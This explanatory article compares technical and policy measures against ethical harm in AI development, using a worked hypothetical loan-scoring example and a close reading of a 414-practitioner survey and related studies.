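# Why AI teams use technical ethics safeguards more than legal and policy ones

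## The measures and what each asks of a team

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems use two broad types of measure to guard against ethical harm. A technical measure is a control on the data, the model or its outputs, such as correcting a skewed set of training records or comparing the model's errors across groups of people. A legal and policy measure, or "policy measure" for short, works through rules, documents, people or procedures, such as a written study of whom the system might hurt. Teams use technical measures more. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) surveyed 414 practitioners. Among those with experience of building AI, the most common answers were cleaning data for bias, monitoring performance, and testing and validation. Impact assessments, work with experts and contingency plans were among the least common.

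A developer with a file of records can carry out some of the six measures in an afternoon, while others need a lawyer's time and a director's signature. Any explanation of why teams use the technical measures more has to start from these differences, so it helps to follow one product through all six.

### Ethics risks and the people who handle them

An ethics risk is the possibility that building or using an AI system will harm people or treat them wrongly. What counts as wrong treatment depends on the principles applied to the system. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer use nine: human rights, privacy, preventing harm, non-discrimination, fairness, transparency, accountability, democracy and the rule of law, and environmental and social responsibility. A loan model can violate several at once by refusing qualified people because of their ethnicity, exposing their bank records and giving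 them no reason for the refusal.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or the impact of a risk. Cleaning the data, for example, makes an unfair refusal less likely. A contingency plan doesn't make one less likely, but it limits how many people suffer before somebody stops the system.

This work involves several roles. A developer or data scientist builds and trains the model. A product manager decides what the product is for, when it ships and what the budget covers, and answers to directors who can stop it. A requirements analyst writes a specification based on legal requirements and what the business and its customers want. A tester, or quality assurance engineer, tries to find faults before customers do. A security or privacy expert protects the data and prepares for breaches. Lawyers advise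 on what is legal, and an ethicist considers questions the law doesn't settle. In a small firm, one person may do three of these jobs, and legal advice may come from an outside firm that charges by the hour.

### Cleaning the data

A hypothetical lender wants a model to screen personal loan applications. It has records of 1,000 past applicants, including each person's income, debts and postcode and the loan officer's decision. Of these applicants, 600 belong to group A and 400 to group B, which might be ethnic groups. The officers approved 360 people in group A (60%) and 140 in group B (35%). A model that learns to imitate those decisions will tend to reproduce the 25-point gap.

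Deleting the column that records the group often fails to prevent discrimination, because other columns carry the same information. If the two groups live in different districts, for example, a postcode identifies the group nearly as well. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, call this the redlining effect. One of their remedies, reweighing, leaves the records unchanged but gives each one a weight that sets how much it counts in training. For each combination of group and decision, the weight is the number of people expected if group and decision were unrelated, divided by the number observed.

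The officers approved 500 of the 1,000 applicants overall, which is half. Had group made no difference, they would have approved half of group A, or 300 people, and half of group B, or 200. The weights follow:

| Group and past decision | Expected count | Observed count | Weight | Observed count × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 600 × 500 ÷ 1,000 = 300 | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |
| A, refused | 600 × 500 ÷ 1,000 = 300 | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
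| B, approved | 400 × 500 ÷ 1,000 = 200 | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |
| B, refused | 400 × 500 ÷ 1,000 = 200 | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |

In group A, approvals now carry a total weight of 300 out of 600, a weighted approval rate of 50%. In group B they carry 200 out of 400, which is also 50%. Group and decision are therefore no longer linked in the training data, while the total weight is still 1,000 and the overall approval rate is unchanged.

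Reweighing is one of several ways to clean the data. Kamiran and Calders also describe "massaging", in which the team changes some of the recorded decisions. The number changed in each group equals the gap in approval rates multiplied by the sizes of the two groups and divided by the total, here 0.25 × 600 × 400 ÷ 1,000 = 60. The developer would relabel 60 refusals in group B as approvals and 60 approvals in group A as refusals, starting with the borderline cases. Both groups would again have a 50% approval rate. This is more intrusive than reweighing because the file no longer matches what the officers did. A third option is to duplicate some records and drop others until each of the four combinations reaches its expected size. This suits learning methods that cannot use weights. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, also lists that limit for reweighing.

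The team can also look for more data. For *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 software professionals from four AI projects. The interviewees described removing harmful material from a dataset and finding extra sources to cover more situations. One had tried to balance the data but conceded that "in reality, we don't always have balanced data".

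Reweighing uses the same arithmetic whatever caused the gap, which is its main weakness. If the loan officers turned down creditworthy people in group B out of prejudice, the weights undo some of the damage. If the records are accurate and members of group A were more likely to repay, the weights push the model towards refusing some people in group A who would have repaid. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated the case of accurate records using datasets of 10,000 invented people, with a medical condition as the typical outcome to predict. In the worst case, a minority group made up a fifth of the data and had the condition more often than everyone else (13.5% against 10%). Reweighing made the model miss an additional 6 percentage points of that group's cases, or about 82 more per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in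 equality came from these extra missed cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a team tracking only accuracy would not have noticed the harm.

The direction carries over to the loan example, but those sizes do not, because approvals are far more common there and the majority group has the higher rate. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the past decisions were prejudiced or accurate. They cannot tell from the 1,000 records, because the lender never found out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

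### Testing and validation

Bias testing means comparing a model's results or errors across groups of people. The lender has kept another 500 past applications out of training, 300 from group A and 200 from group B. Developers call these held-out data. Kamiran and Calders insist on leaving such data unmodified and using the weights only in training, since future applicants will not have weights.

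Suppose the developer first trains a model without weights. On the held-out applications it approves 180 of the 300 people in group A (60%) and 70 of the 200 in group B (35%), just as the officers did. The usual summary is the selection-rate ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher:

35% ÷ 60% = 0.58

The best-known threshold for that number comes from American employment law. Under the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The loan model's ratio is well below 0.8. Group A's approval rate is 60%, so group B's would need to be at least 48% to meet the threshold.

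A lender can borrow the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, but the rule covers employee selection, and even there it was never a strict cutoff. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. The guidelines' future is also in doubt. The National Law Review reported that the commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts, with final action scheduled for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. DLA Piper's *US federal*, a bulletin for employers, reported that the Justice Department had concluded that the guidelines on disparate-impact liability are unconstitutional, but still advised employers to keep monitoring adverse impact.

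The developer then retrains the model with the weights, and the tester repeats the comparison. The new model approves 162 people in group A (54%) and 88 in group B (44%), a ratio of 0.81. The approval rates still differ, even though the weighted rates in the training data are equal, because incomes, debts and postcodes differ between the groups. The model passes only narrowly. With only 500 applications, the 95% confidence interval around 0.81 (the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 0.68 to 0.98, so a careful tester would ask for more data before recording a pass.

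Validation on held-out data checks the model's answers against known ones, which approval rates cannot do. If the model has memorised its training records, its accuracy will drop on new applications. The tester can also count each group's errors separately. For example, among past borrowers who repaid in full, the model might have refused 10% of those in group A and 30% of those in group B. This serious unfairness could exist even if the two groups' approval rates matched exactly.

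But the known answers have limits. If the "right" answer is the officer's past decision, high accuracy only means that the model reproduces the officers' decisions. Repayment is a better standard, but the lender knows who repaid only among people who got a loan. A test also can't expose a problem for people who are missing from its data. One professional whom de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed realized that diversity was important when "our model only recognized actions performed by white people".

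### Monitoring after release

Performance monitoring means tracking a system's inputs, outputs and errors once it is in use. A model that passed its tests may be wrong months later because loan applicants and the economy have changed. Lending errors are slow to appear, since a loan can take a year or more to go bad, so lenders also monitor the scores themselves. A common tool is the population stability index, which compares the current distribution of scores across bands with the distribution at release.

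Suppose that in the month of release 30% of applicants scored in the bottom band, 40% in the middle and 30% at the top, and that a year later the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. For each band the analyst multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and then adds the results:

- bottom band: (0.20 − 0.30) × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.30) = 0.041
- middle band: (0.40 − 0.40) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.40) = 0
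- top band: (0.40 − 0.30) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30) = 0.029

The index is about 0.07. Credit-scoring teams conventionally treat a value under 0.1 as no significant change and a value above 0.25 as a reason to investigate, so nobody at the lender would act on it.

They might be wrong not to, because the index pools all applicants and comes out at 0.07 whichever group moved. In the same example of 1,000 applications a month, 600 come from group A and 400 from group B. If the model approves everyone in the top band and half of each group's middle band, it approved 324 applicants in group A (54%) and 176 in group B (44%) at release. If the whole shift comes from group A, with 100 more of its applicants in the top band and 100 fewer in the bottom band, its approvals rise to 424 (71%), while group B stays at 44%. The selection-rate ratio falls from 0.81 to 0.62 without triggering an alarm.

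In a worse hypothetical case, 40 more applicants from group A land in the top band instead of the bottom one, and 40 from group B move the other way. The pooled shares do not change, so the index is zero, but the ratio is 0.56, slightly below where it was before the lender cleaned anything. The index also cannot detect unfairness that was present on the first day, since it only measures change.

The solution is to compute approval rates and errors for each group every month, alongside the index. The arithmetic is simple, but the lender must know which group each new applicant belongs to. Kamiran and Calders designed their method so that the model needs the group label only during training, and a lender may have good legal reasons not to collect it afterwards. When monitoring reveals a problem, the usual response is again technical. The professionals in the interviews spoke of retraining on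 newer and more varied data, and one mentioned techniques for "concept drift", a change in the relation between a model's inputs and what it should predict.

### Impact assessment

An impact assessment is a written study of whom a system may harm, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it.

1. The product manager and the requirements analyst describe the system in a page or two. It scores applications for personal loans; a low score means refusal; no officer looks at the refusals.
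2. They list everyone whom the system touches. Applicants come first, but the records also contain the finances of partners and guarantors, and the loan officers' own work will change.
3. With the developer, the tester and the privacy expert, they write down what could go wrong for each of these people: a wrongful refusal, a leak of bank records, a decision that nobody can explain.
4. They rate each harm for likelihood and severity. The test results feed in here. A ratio of 0.81 with a wide margin of error makes wrongful refusals in group B fairly likely, and a refused family may turn to much dearer credit, so the harm is serious.
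5. They choose a response to each harm and name the person responsible for it. An officer might review every refusal close to the cut-off, for instance.
6. A director with the power to stop the release reads the document, then signs it, sends it back or ends the project, and sets a date for looking at it again.

The team could not tell from the weights whether the officers' past refusals reflected prejudice, and it will probably not be able to prove an answer. It can at least record in this document which answer it assumed and why, so that someone else can object.

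An assessment's timing greatly affects what it can achieve. Baldwin and colleagues point out that a privacy impact assessment, the version that deals with personal data, normally comes before anyone plans the data collection, yet they found people doing it during testing. By then the lender has already gathered the bank records, so it is too late for the easiest remedy, which is not to collect them. In the same survey, managers and requirements analysts often led the ethics-related assessments. This fits the steps above, which mostly involve describing, listing and getting people to agree. Some laws require such an assessment for certain systems, but otherwise it happens only if someone with authority wants it.

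### Consulting experts

Here the team brings in knowledge it lacks. For the loan model, this could mean a lawyer who specialises in lending discrimination, a credit economist, an ethicist, or a debt adviser with many clients from group B. The adviser may know things that aren't in any dataset, such as which applicants give up halfway through the form.

The team first writes a question narrow enough for experts to answer, such as "May we use ethnicity in training if the model never sees it afterwards?" or "Does postcode act as a stand-in for group in this region?" A broad question like "Is our model ethical?" is likely to draw general remarks instead of usable advice. Next, the product manager finds experts with no stake in the launch date and agrees a fee with them. The company's lawyer draws up a confidentiality agreement and decides what the experts may see, perhaps a summary of the test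 results instead of the raw applications. The experts study the material, question the developers and write down their advice. Finally, the team responds to each recommendation in writing, either describing a change to the system or giving a reason for making none.

Teams can easily skip that last step, and without it a consultation is hard to distinguish from an informal conversation. If the economist recommends dropping postcode and the lender keeps it because removing it would reduce accuracy, the written reply shows who made that choice and why.

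### Contingency plan

A contingency plan is a procedure, agreed in advance, for what to do and who decides if the system causes harm. The lender would first choose the triggers, such as the monthly selection-rate ratio falling below 0.8 or an upheld complaint showing that the model refused someone for an unlawful reason. In the monitoring example, a plan triggered only by the stability index would not have taken effect while the ratio fell to 0.62.

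The plan then names a person who may suspend the model, and a deputy to cover holidays. It gives them that power in advance so that they don't have to find a director outside working hours. It also sets out a fallback, such as having the developer restore the previous version of the model or having loan officers take over the screening. If loan officers would take over, the plan should state how many are needed. At 1,000 applications a month, with each officer handling ten a day over 20 working days, the lender needs five officers whom it can take off other work at short notice.

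The later steps concern the people already affected. The team traces everyone the model has refused since the fault began, an officer reviews those cases, and the lender tells the applicants what happened. De Souza Santos and colleagues heard this work described as crisis response, which covers procedures for resolving a bias after release and for keeping users informed during the repair. The last step is a rehearsal. Saeri and his co-authors list safety drills, emergency shutdown and rollback as examples of incident response, and a drill is the only low-risk way to discover that the deputy has left the company or that nobody kept the previous version.

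### What each measure takes

| Measure | Inputs | Permission | People | It ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning data for bias | Past applications with group labels; a training method that accepts the chosen correction | To use the records and the group label | Developer; privacy expert or lawyer for the label | Weighted approval rates match in the training data |
| Testing and validation | Held-out applications with group labels; known answers; a threshold | To use the held-out records and labels | Tester, developer | Every agreed comparison has a result against its threshold |
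| Performance monitoring | Scores at release, live scores, later repayments; group labels for a fairness check | To log and keep live data | Developer, tester | The system retires; each monthly check ends with a figure |
| Impact assessment | Description of the system, list of affected people, test results | A director's agreement to act on the outcome | Product manager, analyst, developer, tester, privacy expert, director | Every harm has a response and an owner, and the director has signed |
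| Consultation with experts | A narrow question; records or a summary of them | A budget; clearance to show confidential material to outsiders | Product manager, lawyer, outside experts | The team has answered each piece of written advice |
| Contingency plan | Triggers, contacts, a working fallback | Power to suspend the model; a claim on other people's staff | Product manager, developer, security expert, loan officers | A rehearsal succeeds, until the next major change to the system |

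A developer with lawful access to the records could clean, test and monitor the loan model almost alone, and each task produces a number. An impact assessment, a consultation or a contingency plan needs someone outside the development team to give time or authority, and it is complete when people agree that it is. The two kinds of work overlap, though. Cleaning and bias testing both depend on the group label, which raises a legal question before a technical one. A contingency plan is of little use unless a developer has built a rollback that works.

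### How often documents mention each measure

Other people divide the measures differently. The most detailed taxonomy so far was published by Saeri and his co-authors in December 2025. They extracted 831 mitigations from 13 widely discussed documents from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, research reports and a Californian bill. They sorted 815 of these into four categories: operational process (295, or 36%), governance and oversight (248, 30%), transparency and accountability (171, 21%), and technical and security controls (101, 12%). The other 16, such as "avoiding hype", did not fit any category.

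In this taxonomy, the technical category covers measures such as protection against model theft and filters on a model's output. The measures closest to the loan team's technical work are under operational process, where testing and auditing has 127 mitigations, data governance 57 and post-deployment monitoring 50, so the 12% figure doesn't show that technical measures are rare. Operational process also covers incident response, which includes contingency plans and has 30 mitigations. Societal impact assessment, which includes consulting experts, is under governance and has 28, although some risk assessments are counted under risk management, which has 125.

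Testing is near the top of this list as well, and incident response and impact assessment are well below it, which is roughly how practitioners rank them. The two rankings don't confirm each other, because this list is based on how often documents mention a measure, and Saeri and his co-authors warn that frequency need not reflect importance or the rate of adoption. Two of the 13 documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the British government, supply 373 of the 831 entries, so a different drafting style in those two offices would have changed the totals. Most of the documents are also written for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whose situation is very different from that of a lender with a scoring model. Measuring adoption, the share of people or organisations who use a measure, requires surveys and observation.

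## What 414 practitioners reported using

The ranking of the six measures comes from an online survey that researchers at the University of Maine ran in August and September 2024. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) first published the survey in August 2025, in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*. Baldwin and colleagues revised the paper that December and retitled it *Ethics Practices in AI Development*. Respondents described what they and their companies do, and nobody checked their answers against records or watched them at work.

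### Who answered

Two-thirds of the respondents, 276 people, came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific did not let the researchers select people by job, so they instead required recruits to work in a software-related industry, have more than two years of work experience, speak fluent English, know common programming languages and use AI tools at least once a week. These recruits earned an average of $12.58 an hour. The other 138 respondents answered posts on LinkedIn, X, Quora, Kaggle, Hugging Face and several AI sections of Reddit, in return for entry into a raffle for four $25 gift cards.

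The researchers deliberately left ethics out of the invitation because people who care about the subject would have been more likely to respond. Ghanavati's recruitment post on the Hugging Face forum, *Study with AI researchers and development team members*, described the subject only as "AI development activities". The post asked for two years in software development or a related field, whereas the paper says forum recruits needed two years of AI development or research. Someone who had never built an AI system could have answered the post in good faith, but later questions about experience separated such people from the rest.

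After dropping unfinished surveys and two people who had not given consent, Baldwin and colleagues had 530 complete responses. They cut these to 414 by removing responses finished in under three minutes, duplicates, responses in other languages, and 24 whose long, uniform answers looked as if a chatbot had written them. The removals they itemise account for at most 82 of the 116 responses cut, so at least 34 are unexplained. They concede that some machine-written responses may remain and that they may have removed some real professionals.

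The 414 practitioners lived in 43 countries, but most were in North America (201) or Europe (118), with 43 in Africa and only 16 in Asia. The results below cover the 307 who had experience developing AI and exclude the 107 who had none.

| Role | People | Share of the 307 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, architects and data scientists | 142 | 46% |
| Managers and executives | 62 | 20% |
| Requirements analysts and product managers | 39 | 13% |
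| Researchers | 22 | 7% |
| Testers and IT maintenance staff | 20 | 7% |
| Security and privacy experts | 13 | 4% |
| Ethicists and legal staff | 3 | 1% |
| Other | 6 | 2% |

The practitioners all answered one question about the strategies they use against ethical risks, then a set of questions written for their role, which kept the survey under half an hour. The answer options in the role-specific questions differ so much that their percentages can't be compared across roles. Managers chose among company actions such as training courses and committees, and data cleaning was not on their list. Developers chose mostly among ways of handling data and models.

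### The overall ranking

On the common question, practitioners reported using the three technical measures most, and the three policy measures were among the least used. Baldwin and colleagues describe this order in the text but give the percentages only in a chart. The order is relative, so even the lowest-ranked measure could have many users.

The split between technical and policy measures is less clear than those six items suggest. In their summary, the researchers name education and training as a fourth key strategy alongside the three technical ones. Training works through people and doesn't change the model, so it belongs with the policy measures, which means at least one of them did well.

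Teams can clean training data only if they have access to it. Most respondents apparently did, since 77% said they collect, curate and manage data for training, and 85% of those said they train their models in-house. Yet the most popular tools were Google's cloud AI services (49.5%) and interfaces to ready-made models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (42.5%), and Baldwin and colleagues conclude that teams mainly use models trained by others. This seems to conflict with the reports of in-house training, but many respondents may have meant fine-tuning, in which a team trains an existing model further on its own data. Such a team can clean the data it adds but not the data the original developer used.

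The 101 people whose systems use personal data answered two separate questions about protecting it, and they also generally favoured technical measures. To protect stored data, they most often chose encryption and access control, followed by masking or anonymising the records. Fewer chose retention policies, which set how long a company keeps data, or following privacy regulations and standards. But only 36% chose backup and recovery, which is also a technical measure, and about half considered staff training essential for preventing leaks. Managing outside suppliers came last on the question about leaks.

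### Developers

The developers' own question was about bias in particular. The published percentages fit 138 answers, which allows a count for each method.

| Method against bias | Developers choosing it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the model's results | 83 | 60.1% |
| Diverse and representative training data | 67 | 48.6% |
| Regular audits and testing | 61 | 44.2% |
| Regular data cleaning | 60 | 43.5% |
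| Fairness constraints in the model | 46 | 33.3% |
| Bias-aware algorithms | 39 | 28.3% |
| Fine-tuning decision boundaries | 35 | 25.4% |

Peer review and regular ethics impact assessments were also less common than the leading methods, and Baldwin and colleagues class both as policy-related.

The bottom three rows are all technical methods. A fairness constraint makes the training procedure keep the gap between groups below a set limit. A bias-aware algorithm is a learning method designed to reduce such gaps. Fine-tuning a decision boundary means moving the score at which the model's answer changes; a lender might lower the score that an applicant needs for approval. Developers reported using these methods less than looking at the results, broadening the data and cleaning it, all of which a developer might do to any model just to make it work properly. A simple preference for technical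 work over paperwork doesn't explain that difference. The developers' answers divide general engineering practice from specialised fairness work about as clearly as they divide technical measures from policy ones.

Of the 138 developers, 55 did not choose evaluating the model's results as a way to reduce bias, and 78 did not choose data cleaning, even though these were among the most popular methods. Some developers' work may not involve these tasks. For example, a developer who builds the interface around a purchased model might never see its training data.

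The researchers also asked developers to describe, in their own words, how they bring ethics into their code. Of the 115 answers, 22 (fewer than one in five) described work on the data, and one of these mentioned "re-sampling, data augmentation, or bias-correction algorithms". Following guidelines was another common theme, and one developer mentioned mandatory courses and fairly frequent workshops.

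When asked what would help them handle ethics better, 60% of developers chose access to guidelines and best practices, and 55% chose collaboration with AI ethicists and legal experts. Developers may want such help but rarely get it, so the low rank of work with experts doesn't show a lack of interest.

### Managers and analysts

Of 60 managers who reported what their companies do to promote AI ethics, 36 (60%) said their company trains employees in AI ethics, and the same number said it has guidelines for development and deployment. Engaging outside experts and having an ethics committee were each reported by 33 managers (55%), and regular ethics audits by 31 (51.7%). The most and least common measures differ by only five people, so the order means little. If the managers are right, each of these policy measures exists in roughly half of the companies or more.

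Baldwin and colleagues call the audit figure concerning. It may also overstate how common regular audits are, because the managers who reported them may be responsible for them. The same problem affects the effectiveness ratings, in which 35 of 61 managers rated the integration of ethics principles into their products as extremely or moderately effective.

Managers could choose more than one answer when asked who is responsible for making sure that people follow the principles. Of 61 managers, 39 chose the development team, 39 upper management, 26 the legal and compliance team, and 26 the ethics committee. One manager described the limits of this responsibility for a firm that builds to order: "we cannot control the end usage".

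Requirements analysts can raise ethical questions early in a project, and fewer than a quarter said they rarely or never include ethics principles in their specifications. Of the 34 analysts who answered a question about how ethics requirements affect a project, 20 thought they improve the outcome, 10 thought they hinder it to some degree, three saw no effect, and one preferred not to say.

### Testers and security staff

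Testers address bias differently from developers. Of the 15 who answered, 10 (66.7%) said they identify vulnerable groups and test results for them. This was the most common technique among testers but one of the least common among developers. Nine (60%) test with diverse groups of users. Only three (20%) check whether developers have implemented fairness constraints correctly, which is unsurprising if few developers implement them.

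These shares are rough because they come from only 15 testers. Even if the testers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 10 out of 15 would run from about 42% to 85%. The difference from the developers still makes sense as a division of labour, since developers fix what goes into the model and testers look for the people it fails.

Of the 13 security and privacy experts, 12 answered a question about what their companies do about AI-related security and privacy risks. Eleven chose access controls and user authentication, and seven chose encryption. Security departments used these measures long before they had AI systems to protect. Six experts reported incident response plans for AI breaches, and six reported regular audits. Only four said they work with AI developers to identify risks, and only four said they use privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a team use data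 while exposing less of it.

The incident response figure matters because an incident response plan is a type of contingency plan. Half of the people most likely to write and maintain such a plan report one, but they make up only 4% of the 307 who answered the common question.

### Answers by principle

Respondents with development experience could also describe the risks to each of the nine ethics principles and how they deal with them. The percentages appear to be based on only about 50 to 60 answers per principle, so each represents a small number of people, but the measures they mentioned varied by principle. On data protection, a quarter described technical security solutions. On human rights, 10% mentioned guidelines for AI, twice as many as mentioned monitoring a system. On democracy and the rule of law, 22% mentioned ethical guidelines and 15% mentioned following regulations.

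Some principles are much easier to address with technical measures than others. A developer can encrypt a bank record to protect privacy but has no equivalent technique for the rule of law, so people asked about the rule of law will mention rules, if they mention any measures at all. A survey focused on bias and privacy would therefore find more technical work than one focused on democracy, even if the same people answered both.

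The share of practitioners who wrote that there were no risks ranged from 20% for transparency to 49% for environmental and social responsibility. For each principle, between 20% and 29% preferred not to say.

### Regional differences

Baldwin and colleagues report that North American developers favour technical solutions, while European developers more often choose methods that involve people outside the team. The counts give little support to the claim about North American developers.

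The percentages imply that 72 of the 138 developers worked in North America. Of these, 34 (47.2%) chose data cleaning and 31 (43.1%) chose regular bias audits and testing. By subtraction, 26 of the other 66 developers (39%) chose data cleaning and 30 (45%) chose audits and testing. North Americans therefore chose audits and testing slightly less often than everyone else. They chose data cleaning more often, but chance alone could easily produce that eight-point gap between groups this small.

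The European preference for user feedback has firmer support. In Europe, 55.3% of developers chose it, which matches 21 people out of 38. User feedback was not among the four most popular methods overall, so at most 60 developers chose it, including at most 39 of the 100 outside Europe. The gap is therefore at least 16 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, though 38 people is still a small sample for generalizing about Europe. The other European figure is probably a mistake. Baldwin and colleagues report 43.06% for identifying and examining vulnerable groups, but no whole number of people out of 38 gives that percentage, and it is identical to the figure for audits in North America.

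Developers in the rest of the world most often chose diverse and representative training data (58.6%).

Managers outside North America and Europe stood out most, with 86.7% reporting regular ethics audits and 73.3% each reporting staff training and work with outside experts. These percentages are consistent with a group of 15. If the group was that size, it included 13 of the 31 managers who reported audits, and only 18 of the other 45 managers (40%) reported them. North American managers most often reported an ethics committee (57.1%) and European managers most often reported guidelines (63.6%), but neither figure is far from the average for all managers. These answers do little to establish the paper's broader conclusion that Europeans are more open to policy-based solutions, though it may well be correct.

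### Personal strategies and company practice

Impact assessments rank low among the strategies that people in the survey choose, but when asked directly whether their company conducts ethics-related risk and impact assessments, most of those who answered said yes. This included about 53% of requirements analysts, 69 of 107 developers (64.5%) and 8 of 13 testers. Of the other developers, 26 said no, seven were unsure and five preferred not to say.

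Developers who skipped the question don't account for this. Of the 142 developers in the sample, 35 gave no answer. Even if all 35 worked for companies without such assessments, the share of developers whose companies had them would still be 49%.

The other two low-ranking measures show something similar once the question is about the company.

| Measure | Place among chosen strategies | Reports that the company uses it |
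|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Among the least used | About 53% of analysts; 69 of 107 developers; 8 of 13 testers |
| Work with experts | Among the least used | 33 of 60 managers |
| Contingency plan | Among the least used | 6 of 12 security experts, for AI security or privacy breaches |

The columns may differ because people answered the common question about their own work. Suppose the lender in the loan example has 20 people working on its model, of whom two write the impact assessment and 12 handle data. All 20 can truthfully say that the company conducts assessments, but if asked what they do themselves, only two would name assessments, while 12 would name data cleaning. Adoption of impact assessments is then 100% by the first count and 10% by the second, and both are correct. A company needs only one assessment of a system, however many people build it, so a survey that counts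 what individuals do will make this kind of measure look rare.

This would shrink the imbalance considerably, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the yes answers are weak. Baldwin and colleagues quote respondents' descriptions of what they did. One developer's company runs "regular security and compliance assessments" of all the software it ships, which may never check whether the software treats people unfairly. Another wrote only "Peer reviews". A third described looking at earlier cases for possible pitfalls. A tester reported that the work "was done as part of the initial part" and that things were streamlined afterward. None of these is clearly an impact assessment like the one the lender's team wrote, and a stricter question would have excluded some of them.

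The form of the questions probably also contributed to the difference in answers. People going through a long list tick what comes to mind as their own practice. When they are asked directly whether their employer assesses its products for risk, yes is the respectable answer. "Risk and impact assessments" is also a broader category than the "ethical and privacy impact assessments" on the common list. One tester still said no, explaining that the company did no such assessments because it lacked the resources and processes.

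Individual practitioners name technical measures more often than policy ones as their own strategies, but about half or more of those asked report that their company has some version of the policy measures. The survey therefore doesn't show that companies neglect policy measures, though the quoted answers are not encouraging about how good those measures are.

Baldwin and colleagues did not test what leads a person to choose a technical measure over a policy one. Their statistical models predict how familiar people are with ethics principles, how often they consider them and how they view regulation. Some of the models include the strategies people chose as possible predictors of these outcomes.

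## The view that the imbalance depends on who is asked

Developers asked how they reduce ethical risks will mostly describe work on data and models, because that is their job, while lawyers would mention contracts and assessments. The ranking that Baldwin and colleagues found may therefore reflect the respondents' occupations more than their companies' practices. If so, the imbalance should be smaller or absent in studies with different questions and respondents.

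### The case that the imbalance is overstated

Only three of the 307 people whose answers produced the ranking were ethicists or legal staff. If all three chose impact assessments, they would add one percentage point to the total.

Such people are scarce in the industry too. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of people who work on AI ethics at eight technology companies, describes their teams as new and small, with contractors and volunteers filling some essential roles. Even a perfectly recruited survey of software workers will include few of them, yet they may do much of a company's policy work. Surveying more of them would add technical answers as well as policy ones, because the study counts measuring harms, managing software tools and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) as ethics work, along with internal guidance and audits.

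Managers are a larger group, so their weight in the total matters more. In a hypothetical example using the survey's 142 developers and 62 managers, 20% of developers and 60% of managers use a policy measure. That is about 28 developers and 37 managers, or 32% of the 204 people. If the two roles count equally, the figure is the average of 20% and 60%, which is 40%. Adding a technical measure that is more popular with developers shows how the order can change:

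| Hypothetical measure | Developers | Managers | All 204 people | Roles counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy measure | 20% | 60% | 32% | 40% |
| Technical measure | 50% | 25% | 42% | 37.5% |

Data cleaning, the technical measure, leads impact assessments by ten points when each person counts equally, but trails slightly when each role counts equally. The order can reverse only because people in different roles ranked the two measures differently. If managers had also chosen data cleaning more often than impact assessments, no weighting of the two groups would put impact assessments ahead.

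The wording of the question also matters. As in the loan example, policy measures look more common when people describe their company instead of their own work. In *AI Ethics* (2022), a survey of 99 practitioners and lawmakers from 20 countries, 77% said their organisations consider ethical aspects in AI processes or develop policies for AI projects, 12% said no, and 10% were unsure. One discussion of ethics in one project would be enough for a yes.

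Other questions can steer people towards technical answers. *Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) surveyed practitioners about their main strategies for preventing problems. The paper illustrates this question with two examples, balancing the dataset and choosing a specific algorithm. If respondents saw the same examples, they had a strong hint to give technical answers.

The labels "technical" and "policy" are also open to dispute. A contingency plan isn't inherently legal, since restoring an earlier version of the loan model is engineering and having loan officers take over is staffing. Work with experts could mean hiring a lawyer or a statistician. Without these two measures, the policy group would have only impact assessments near the bottom of the ranking, and staff training would still be near the top. This objection weakens the description of the ranking as technical against policy,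 but it doesn't change the ranking itself, in which practitioners reported contingency plans less than data cleaning.

Some respondents who ticked "cleaning data for bias" may not have looked for bias. Developers routinely delete duplicate records and fill in missing values, and someone who does this could tick the box without ever comparing one group with another. If half of all respondents ticked it but only three in five of those had looked for bias, the true figure would be 30%.

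Finally, people like to give answers that reflect well on them, which could bias the surveys in either direction. A developer may exaggerate how carefully they check data, and a manager may exaggerate what the ethics committee does. If the second kind of exaggeration is more common, the real imbalance is larger than the surveys suggest.

### What executives say

If the answer depends on who is asked, executives should report more policy measures than developers do. In February and March 2024, Stanford University and the consulting firm Accenture collected 1,000 survey responses from senior people at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) scored each company from 0 to 100 on organisational maturity and on operational maturity. Organisational maturity covers structures and processes, such as a risk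 management framework, staff training and support from the chief executive. Operational maturity covers specific measures applied to AI systems, such as comparing performance across demographic groups or logging a model's outputs.

| Level | Score | Companies at this level, organisational | Companies at this level, operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Up to 12.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Assessing | 12.5 to 37.5 | 2.7% | 43.3% |
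| Determined | 37.5 to 62.5 | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Managed | 62.5 to 87.5 | 63.4% | 6.0% |
| Optimized | Above 87.5 | 8.9% | 0.8% |

About 72% of companies reached one of the top two levels for organisation, while 7% did so for operation. Reuel and colleagues interpret this as a gap between planning and execution. At face value, large companies have plenty of policy and few working controls, which is the reverse of the practitioners' ranking.

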